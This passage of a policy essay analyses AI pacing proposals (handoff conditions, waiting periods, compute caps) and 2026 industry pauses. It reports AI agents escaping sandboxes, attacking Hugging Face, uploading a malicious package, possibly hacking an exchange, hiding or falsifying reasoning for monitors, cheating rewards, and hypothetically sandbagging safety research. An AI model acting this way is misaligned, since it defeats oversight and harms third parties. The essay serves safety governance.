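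Their list of ways to buy time also includes weapons, such as drones and missiles for attacking data centers. They call this work obviously dangerous and warn that AI systems could hijack the weapons. This work would also give other countries a strong reason to distrust the pause.

### What AI systems must show before a handoff

All this work leads up to the handoff, after which AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. They would also deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned model, and make the strategic decisions. Humans could still give advice and would keep the authority to correct the systems or shut them down, but they would no longer check most of the work.

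The first condition is that the systems do not scheme or seek power, and that they accept correction through official channels. Redwood Research considers ruling out scheming a large part of the difficulty. The second is competence at hard, vague problems, roughly at the level of the best human experts in safety research and strategy. A system that writes brilliant code but has poor judgment about what to build next would not meet this condition. The third is that the systems stay aligned for what is, to them, a very long time. Redwood Research imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies working at 50 times human speed for months, which gives each copy a decade or two of experience. In that time, they might drift from their original aims or talk one another into strange beliefs.

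AIs that build their successors need only be good enough that each generation is better aligned and wiser than the one before. Early flaws will shrink if the AIs meet this standard and grow if they fall short. Redwood Research calls the range of AIs that meet it a "basin of good deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but does not know how hard it is to reach.

Redwood Research mostly rejects the objection that human experts disagree too much about AI risk for anyone to tell what good judgment looks like. It thinks systems with judgment as good as that of Nate Soares or Jared Kaplan would be good enough, even though the two disagree a great deal, because mistakes within that range would make the work slower, perhaps five times slower, without ruining it. This is a big assumption, since some of the disagreement is about whether anyone should build the next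 system at all.

Greenblatt and Larsen end the pause at this point because, once AI can do all of the relevant work, human checking becomes the slowest part. If the AI systems really are trustworthy, keeping humans in charge of every step would use up the lead without adding much safety. The systems could also decide to continue the delay. Redwood Research estimates that, after a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, but most of the danger is that the start will not be good.

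The alternatives also take too long. One is to copy human brains into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI and would not have to trust it. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort even with help from powerful AI, and he thinks it is almost hopeless in plan C.

Redwood Research would hand control to AI systems once its best guess was that trusting them was better than the alternatives. It admits that a handoff at that point might be extremely risky if time is running out. A company with a rival one month behind might therefore hand control to systems that it would have rejected with a year to spare.

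### How much work AI labor adds

A pause of three months would be very short for human researchers alone. With AI doing most of the work, it could be worth considerably more. How much more depends mainly on the part of the work that AI cannot speed up, such as people reading results and deciding what to do next, or training runs that take as long as they take. If h is that part and everything else goes s times faster, then

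overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes ten times faster. The work as a whole then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster, so three months are enough for work that would otherwise take about eleven. The table shows the same calculation for other invented values.

| Part that cannot be sped up | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 50 times faster |
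|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 6 months |

If people have to do a fifth of the work, three months can produce at most fifteen months' worth of work, however fast the AI is. Reducing the human share from 20% to 10% raises the output to 16 months' worth, while making the AI five times faster raises it to only 14. This favors practical preparations by the company, such as writing tests in advance and agreeing on who decides what, over a more capable model. It also casts doubt on Kwa's example of a tenfold research speed-up, which is possible only if less than a tenth of the work cannot be sped up.

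According to Amdahl's law in computer engineering, the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can be done. Redwood Research uses this to argue against waiting for smarter AI before a handoff. If people need several months to make the handoff safe anyway, it makes little difference whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do.

The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. They can partly work at the same time, which would help. But a scheming model could do its safety research badly on purpose, and the extra months would then be worth very little.

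Greenblatt and Larsen's own estimates span just as wide a range. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would speed up AI research at their default stopping point is 5 to 100 times, though he is not at all sure of it. Greenblatt estimates the speed-up to safety research by raising the general speed-up to the power 0.6, which gives a range of about 2.6 to 16 times. Three months of safety research would then equal between eight months and four years of research without the speed-up. The top of that range is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag a little further behind at higher speeds.

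AI labor also needs computing power, and a company that stops training more capable models has plenty to spare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee that work. These figures would help outsiders tell whether a company used the pause for safety work or to quietly launch a product.

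### How fast safety work went in 2026

The finished safety project with the clearest dates is a modest one, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic set out to build it in February 2026. The method had to do at least as well as all the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such tricks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, twelve weeks ahead of schedule.

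That still took seven and a half months, even though the problem was well defined, success had a clear measure, and the team had a technical approach in mind from the start. The bounties that the company used for comparison ran for nearly five of those months. A team working during a pause might have had more people and computers but could not have made the outsiders work much faster.

Much of the other work in a buffer lacks such a clear measure of success, and AI is worse at it. Greenblatt and Larsen find current models better at programming and AI research than at safety research. Models also designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who did not find them useful, and a company preparing a handoff would need many new evaluations.

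Research on what happens inside models is somewhere in between. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work, but now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). If AI labor made 6 to 18 months of such work go 3.6 times faster, it would take about two to five months, roughly the length of a buffer. However, these researchers already have a lot of help from AI, so the further gain would probably be smaller.

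However, Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 bumpers plan relied partly on models being unable to do much more silent reasoning than they could then. That assumption already looks doubtful, so some of the work in a buffer may go into replacing a monitoring method that used to require no extra work.

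### Which tasks fit into a few months

A buffer of three or four months would allow several rounds of repair and retraining, if each starts from a saved copy of the model rather than a new pretraining run. It would also leave time for contests between teams that hide flaws and teams that look for them, and for prototypes of tools for checking on rivals. In all of this work, researchers find out fairly quickly whether they have succeeded.

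A company could not build security against the most capable governments, fully understand its models, or get inspectors into other countries' data centers in a few months. To have any of these in place for a pause, it has to start years earlier.

Tests for the handoff itself are the hardest work to do in a few months. Redwood Research expects this work to be "a huge mess" if people have only that long, perhaps while models are still improving, because it depends on human judgment that AI cannot replace until it is nearly ready for the handoff. A few years would make it much easier. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building good tests may be most of the difficulty of this part of the agenda. A company could do much of that earlier on weaker models, by collecting unpublished research, agreeing on what counts as a pass and finding out which kinds of test carry over from one model to the next.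 Otherwise, it would probably spend most of its buffer writing the tests instead of running them on the real system.

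## How far a waiting period delays later AI systems

The waiting period Amodei proposed in November 2026 would keep each markedly stronger model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days. This would spread the delay over many models, whereas a company that takes its whole buffer at once has to pick the right moment. Research continues with the previous model in the meantime, so a 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, but these delays add up over several generations.

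### What the rule would forbid

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal at length. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad range of activities. At the harmless end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks no company should pursue. He offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two. An agency could later make the wait much longer than 90 days. Gould and Bostock quote his comparison with a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

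In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers a law that applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety tests, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, and wait a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor could clear one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new one could stop it.

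Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its waiting period. annawang considered forbidding this, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate while training was paused, and the next model might be a bigger advance over the last one.

The wait also guarantees testers some time with each model. annawang expects testers to need more time as models improve, because problems with swarms of agents, long tasks or memory take longer to appear. METR's last review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would have fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic's 14 days would have covered less than a fifth of it.

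### Two generations of models

An example with invented numbers shows how much time a company loses to a waiting period. The company's current model, A, lets it do research twice as fast as its staff could alone. On 1 March it finishes model B, which would raise that to three times as fast. The next model, C, requires research that would take the staff a year without AI.

With no waiting period, the company puts B to work immediately and finishes C in four months, on 1 July. With a 60-day wait, it works with A for two months and gets through four months' worth of research. B then needs another two and two-thirds months for the remaining eight months' worth. C is about 20 days late, which is a third of the wait. In general,

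delay = wait × (1 − speed with the old model / speed with the new model).

The delay would be five or six days if B were only 10% faster than A, and 40 days if B were three times as fast.

Model C then has its own waiting period, during which the company works with B. If C is again one and a half times as fast as B, the company loses another 20 days, and the next model, D, is 40 days late. After six generations like this, the total delay is 120 days, twice as long as a single wait.

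A waiting period delays later systems more when progress is faster. If a stronger model arrived every month and each had to wait 60 days before use, the waits would overlap, and the company would always do its research with a model at least 60 days old. At today's pace, a model that old is only slightly worse than the newest. But once models improve so fast that the newest does research twice as quickly as one from 60 days earlier, the wait halves the company's research speed.

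### What the two modelling exercises found

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has built a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Lifland used the model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. These estimates are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock ran the same group's latest model but measured the delay to superintelligence.

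| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The results differ mainly because they measure delays to different milestones. Superintelligence comes last, after the company has gone through more waiting periods, and the later ones set it back more because progress is faster by then. For a 14-day wait, the delay grows from two weeks to four and then to a little over five. The 60-day figures fit this pattern if the lower end of Lifland's range for white-collar work is for the shorter wait.

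The two exercises therefore agree, but neither confirms the other, because an error in their shared model would affect both. That model assumes that research never stops and that AI's contribution to it keeps growing.

Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and calls both assumptions generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large improvement into ten small ones and never have to wait. annawang's version makes this harder by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements eventually add up to a large one.

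Longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. This is probably because a long wait slows progress itself, so the newest model has less time to pull ahead of the one in use. The decline is gentle, though, and extending the wait by 46 days, from 14 to 60, would still add 89 days of delay.

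### Why delaying one training run does so little

Lifland also modelled Anthropic's other measure, a single six-week delay of pretraining, and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

This estimate is far below the six weeks by which the company postpones its most important training run, because its other research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts, it can use any better training methods that staff and AI systems have found during the wait. The company therefore recovers most of the six weeks, at least in capability. For the same reason, a 14-day wait that applies to every model delays AI much more than a single six-week delay.

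A six-week pause may still be very useful for safety work, even if it barely changes when the new model arrives or how capable it is. The company can use the time to fix its security or its training data before the model exists.

### How much AI improves in that time

Time horizons give a rough sense of what these delays are worth. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of

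2^(t/3.6),

which is about 1.3 for six weeks and 3.2 for six months. The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At this rate they would reach about 35 hours six weeks later and 86 hours after six months.

A developer that stopped everything for six weeks would give up the growth from 27 to 35 hours. Delaying one pretraining run would give up only two or three days of progress, or about 2%. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay later systems by 126 days, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in growth. If AI shortens the doubling time near the threshold, the same delay will mean more lost growth.

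The delay looks small in calendar time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the group's median date for the second milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would move that date to between October and December 2027.

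The date itself is far less certain than this. ronbodkin built a variant of the group's model with a different assumption about research taste. Part of research taste is telling whether a result that looks good on a test will be useful in the real world, which is hard to check and so hard to train. If AI gets better at this a sixth as fast as the original model assumes, the second milestone moves from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, about four times as much as the longest wait Amodei recommends. I therefore trust the modelled delays more for comparing policies than for predicting how many days a policy will gain.

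Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. They are right about the 60-day wait, which would delay later systems by about a third of a year. Amodei also proposed letting an agency extend the wait, and his framework for legislation includes risk assessments, outside testing and other measures to slow development. But if each day of waiting delays later systems by about 2.1 days, a full year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably more because longer waits add less delay per day.

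### Longer waits and public release

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had already suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Models would then probably reach the public before companies used them in their own research, which would give society more time to respond. The wait would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

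The group also mentions a political advantage. The wait has a large effect only if AI improves itself very quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect, and may be willing to accept it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its monitors to catch a user building a biological weapon can't trust them to catch a swarm of agents corrupting the next model's training data. Without such a rule, he expects the leading companies to release less and less of what they use themselves, because release takes a lot of work that does nothing for the next model. As progress speeds up, even a constant delay leaves the public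 further behind.

Companies could still take the time to build safeguards before release, which would probably make the total delay longer than under Amodei's rule. Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it while American companies wait. Rivals could still distill the models by training on their answers to ordinary questions. Unlike Patel's rule, Amodei's lets a company keep a new model away from copiers during the wait.

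### Limiting computing power instead

Lifland considers waiting periods promising but prefers limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year.

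In one example, a company without a limit uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. After a shift to roughly the proposed level, capability research gets 19% and customers get 51%. The company can sell the computing power it no longer uses for research, which makes this kind of slowdown easier to afford than leaving chips idle.

One reason the effect is so large is that research needs both people with ideas and chips to test them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

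speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45,

where labor includes the work of AI systems. A reduction from 64% to 15% leaves a company with 0.23 times as much computing power for research. If labor stays the same, progress falls to 0.23^0.45, or about 52% of its old speed. To slow research as much, a waiting period would have to withhold a model that made labor 3.3 times as productive, and a 60-day-old model is not that far behind at present. The cap would actually slow progress further, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments.

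Tadepalli also doubts METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. If that is right, a rule that only withholds the newest model would not prevent much of the acceleration. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic did give its researchers more computing power, which is likely but hard to confirm from outside the company.

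A fixed percentage cap gets weaker over time, however. In ronbodkin's model, computing power grows to about 2.8 times its previous level each year. At that rate, 15% of a company's chips after 17 months would provide as much computing power as 64% did when the cap began. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

The two policies also slow AI at different times. A cap has its full effect from the first day. The AI Futures Project found that, compared with its proposed limits on computing power, a nine-month wait allows faster progress when AI capability is low and slower progress when it is high. This favors the waiting period, because extra time is worth most when AI is highly capable. However, if a government loses interest or a company finds a way around the rule before then, the waiting period will have achieved very little.

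elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post by Lifland and Dean under their forum names, judges caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, the cap to slow things down immediately and the wait for its longer-term benefits. They think the two are close enough that people should push for whichever is clearly easier to pass.

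### Checking that companies comply

An auditor who enforces a cap has to tell capability research from everything else. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job run on their chips and that AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable would count toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean concede on the proposal's website that this basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. With a 15% cap, an error of six percentage points would let a company do 40% more capability research than the rule allows.

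Companies could also move the work elsewhere. For example, an outside firm could buy access to a company's models, use them to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' conversations. It also suggests making companies publish the code and results from the share of computing power reserved for safety. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would then pay for discoveries that its competitors got for free.

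An auditor can check a waiting period partly by comparing a model's hash with a date, but also has to know what the company does with the model during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody is monitoring. Checking the wait therefore takes much the same records of computing power as checking a cap, so a company that sets up this record-keeping for one policy has done most of the work for the other.

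The smaller delay would preserve more of the American lead if other countries kept going. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. A four-month delay would use up between half and all of that lead, and a one-year delay would exceed it. But the group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because it would have less to copy. Even on that estimate, a one-year delay would use up most of the lead unless China slowed down too. Larsen and Dean implicitly accept this limit, since they want governments to spend the year putting a more durable policy in place.

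## Delays that AI companies made in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training runs in 2026, for periods from about a week to about two months, although no law required them to. The delays were much shorter than the one-year slowdown that Larsen and Dean propose, but they are the best evidence so far of how a leading developer behaves when it decides to wait.

### Claude Mythos Preview

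In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the general public because it was far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

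Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. So the evidence that the model would have helped attackers is stronger than the evidence that it helped the organizations in the program.

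Those organizations probably had a head start of more than two months, because the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made it less useful to attackers. The head start ended about five months after the announcement, when attackers could download GLM-5.3, a comparable model without such safeguards.

Like other release delays, this one was a precaution against customers who might misuse the model, and it did not protect against harm a model might do without being asked. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

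### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, and shut them down. Later that month, it paused part of its training for two weeks because of the accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also attributed the slowdown to preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. Rapid progress in its internal research had also made stronger safeguards more urgent.

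The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs, tests and product work continued. OpenAI used the time to monitor its models more closely and isolate its test environments better, and said it had "incurred great cost" in the process.

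The attack also changed what Altman said about the speed of AI development. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt to each new level of capability.

### The September endorsements

By early September, other people at the top of the industry were saying much the same. On 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. Then, on 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing and wrote that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

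He proposed three steps, listed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then bring authoritarian governments into the effort as far as possible.

Altman and Musk were among those who agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not have to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before dealing with safety.

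The only firm commitment Anthropic and OpenAI made that week was to give the evaluators access. Anthropic promised them offices, badges and company laptops, and had begun working with them by the end of November. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is being careful, but they don't slow its work. Both men looked mainly to cooperation between companies, and to some extent to governments, to bring about the slowdown.

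Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that even the speed limit would be worth having, because a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other, though the comparison works best if both sides slow down.

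ABC News lists several obstacles to any coordinated slowdown, including competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump. OpenAI postponed its planned share sale until after 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet without permission and sent queries to a public chatbot. This did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. But Kahn points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that it was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures less than five weeks earlier. In arguing that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

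OpenAI stopped the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its decision to also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had made further attempts to break its own defenses. The pause did not cover less capable models.

Training resumed on 1 October, at most 11 days after the full pause began and six days after its announcement on 25 September. OpenAI made the restart public on 23 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers released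 corrected versions.

This is a good example of safety work that fits into a short pause. The task was clear, AI could do much of it, and an agent that got out had obviously found a flaw. The work was also narrow. In a week and a half, a company can learn how to keep an agent off the internet more reliably, but it is very unlikely to learn why the agent tried to get out.

Outsiders could not check much of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the repairs. The public account of the September escape may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that the research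 firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on internal debates at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

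The sources had two main technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at getting rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The second was that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning models write before they act, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. This second problem is a more serious form of the one Lindsey describes.

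It is hard to know how common these views are. The sources are anonymous, "many" is vague, and alarmed people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources work with unreleased models, and the Hugging Face attack, which also involved such models, makes their account more plausible.

One idea under discussion was to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. This would keep the models away from criminals, but the companies could still use them in their own research, and the public would know less about what the companies had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed a model's pretraining to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow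 its releases.

Employees at both companies also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Six days later, Amodei gave details of the six-week delay in his second essay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment before pretraining began in January. Unlike OpenAI, it was not responding to an accident, and Amodei wrote that the company had no credible concern that one had occurred.

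The delay did not affect the models that customers already used. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. They came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), which do much of the work of making models more capable.

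Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company itself will decide whether it is satisfied. The delay was still under way in early December, so there were no results to publish.

Anthropic also began a trial of the 14-day waiting period. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the rule applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". Amodei presented it as an experiment and a small first step toward a legal speed limit.

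### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They think companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going past each limit.

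*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. OpenAI argued that the limits had to be shared so that careful companies would not fall behind, and pointed out that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

Similarly, one of the principles for legislation in Amodei's essay is to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Both proposals amount to a conditional pause with no fixed length. It might last weeks if the safeguards turned out to be easy to build, or never end if nobody could build them. Altman and Brockman's statement implies that they would accept an endless pause.

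They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). They took the idea from Pachocki, who had proposed common limits the week before and expects important new abilities to appear when the logarithm of this score falls to about 0.68–0.7. Besides Kaplan's objection that such scores leave out later stages of training, the scores are hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict.

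Suppose, for illustration, that one model scores 0.80 per token. A second model that predicts the text equally well, but cuts it into 20% more tokens, would score

0.80 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67,

and would seem to have passed Pachocki's range already. Companies could avoid this by measuring the score per character.

The larger gaps are political. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They say only that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This fairly describes the essay's immediate effect, because OpenAI could sign it and change nothing at first. But if the companies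 agreed on even one numerical limit, outsiders could at least accuse them of breaking it.

### Whether the delays were a real sacrifice

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thinks it belongs in a satirical newspaper that the head of one of the biggest AI companies worries about the speed of AI and wishes somebody would act. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had stopped training twice in three months. But both times it stopped after its agents had escaped, when continuing to train in a system it knew to be broken would have risked lawsuits and worse accidents. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop without such pressure.

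Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident forced it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post saw it as one of several costly steps, along with transferring researchers and working on security. The commenter thought the company was following its long-standing position, which is to ask for everyone to slow down together but not to stop alone unless it thinks disaster is inevitable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

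Another reader suspected "safety-washing", because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and need its chips for the later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company would be presenting an ordinary six-week gap between two large runs as a safety pause.

The staff transfers count against this theory. The later stages are mostly reinforcement learning, so a company that was just moving on to them would want to keep its reinforcement learning experts where they were. But 100 people may be a small part of those teams. The best evidence would be a record of how Anthropic divided its computing power before and after November. Anthropic itself has proposed that developers report this kind of figure.

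A third reader argued that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an insider would expose it if it were fake. This seems likely enough, since two dozen people had just talked to Axios about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. But an insider could only expose a clear lie, and a well-timed gap in the training schedule would be hard to call a lie.

Anthropic lost only two or three days' worth of capability progress by Lifland's estimate, which is a good argument for the delay, even though critics can also cite it as a flaw. If Anthropic can get six weeks of extra work on security and alignment while losing so little progress, its competitors have little excuse for not doing the same. But Anthropic can't claim to have given society much more time to prepare.

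Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not show that the delay caused it, but it is hard to argue that the announcement hurt the company. Before the real delays, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion on LessWrong, described a scenario in which a company lost perhaps $2 billion of its value every day that it held back its models. That scenario was much harsher, because the company had failed its own safety checks and could neither release its current model nor finish the next.

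It is difficult to tell from the timing whether the delay was partly a sales tactic. On 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. It would probably have announced the delay before the offering if it expected investors to be impressed, and would have waited if it expected them to be frightened. It may also have had neither reaction in mind. A reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit, as Amodei himself says, and the company could have had that motive and still been genuinely cautious.

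Mowshowitz has a different objection, which would hold even if every delay was sincere. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies will follow, and believes this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. To stay in the lead, Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence, which makes the others race as well. Mowshowitz thinks this would be worthwhile only if Anthropic set a high enough standard, and calls its standard "woefully inadequate". On this view, a six-week pause makes up for little of the speed that Anthropic has added to the race since its founding. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks setting an example justifies it.

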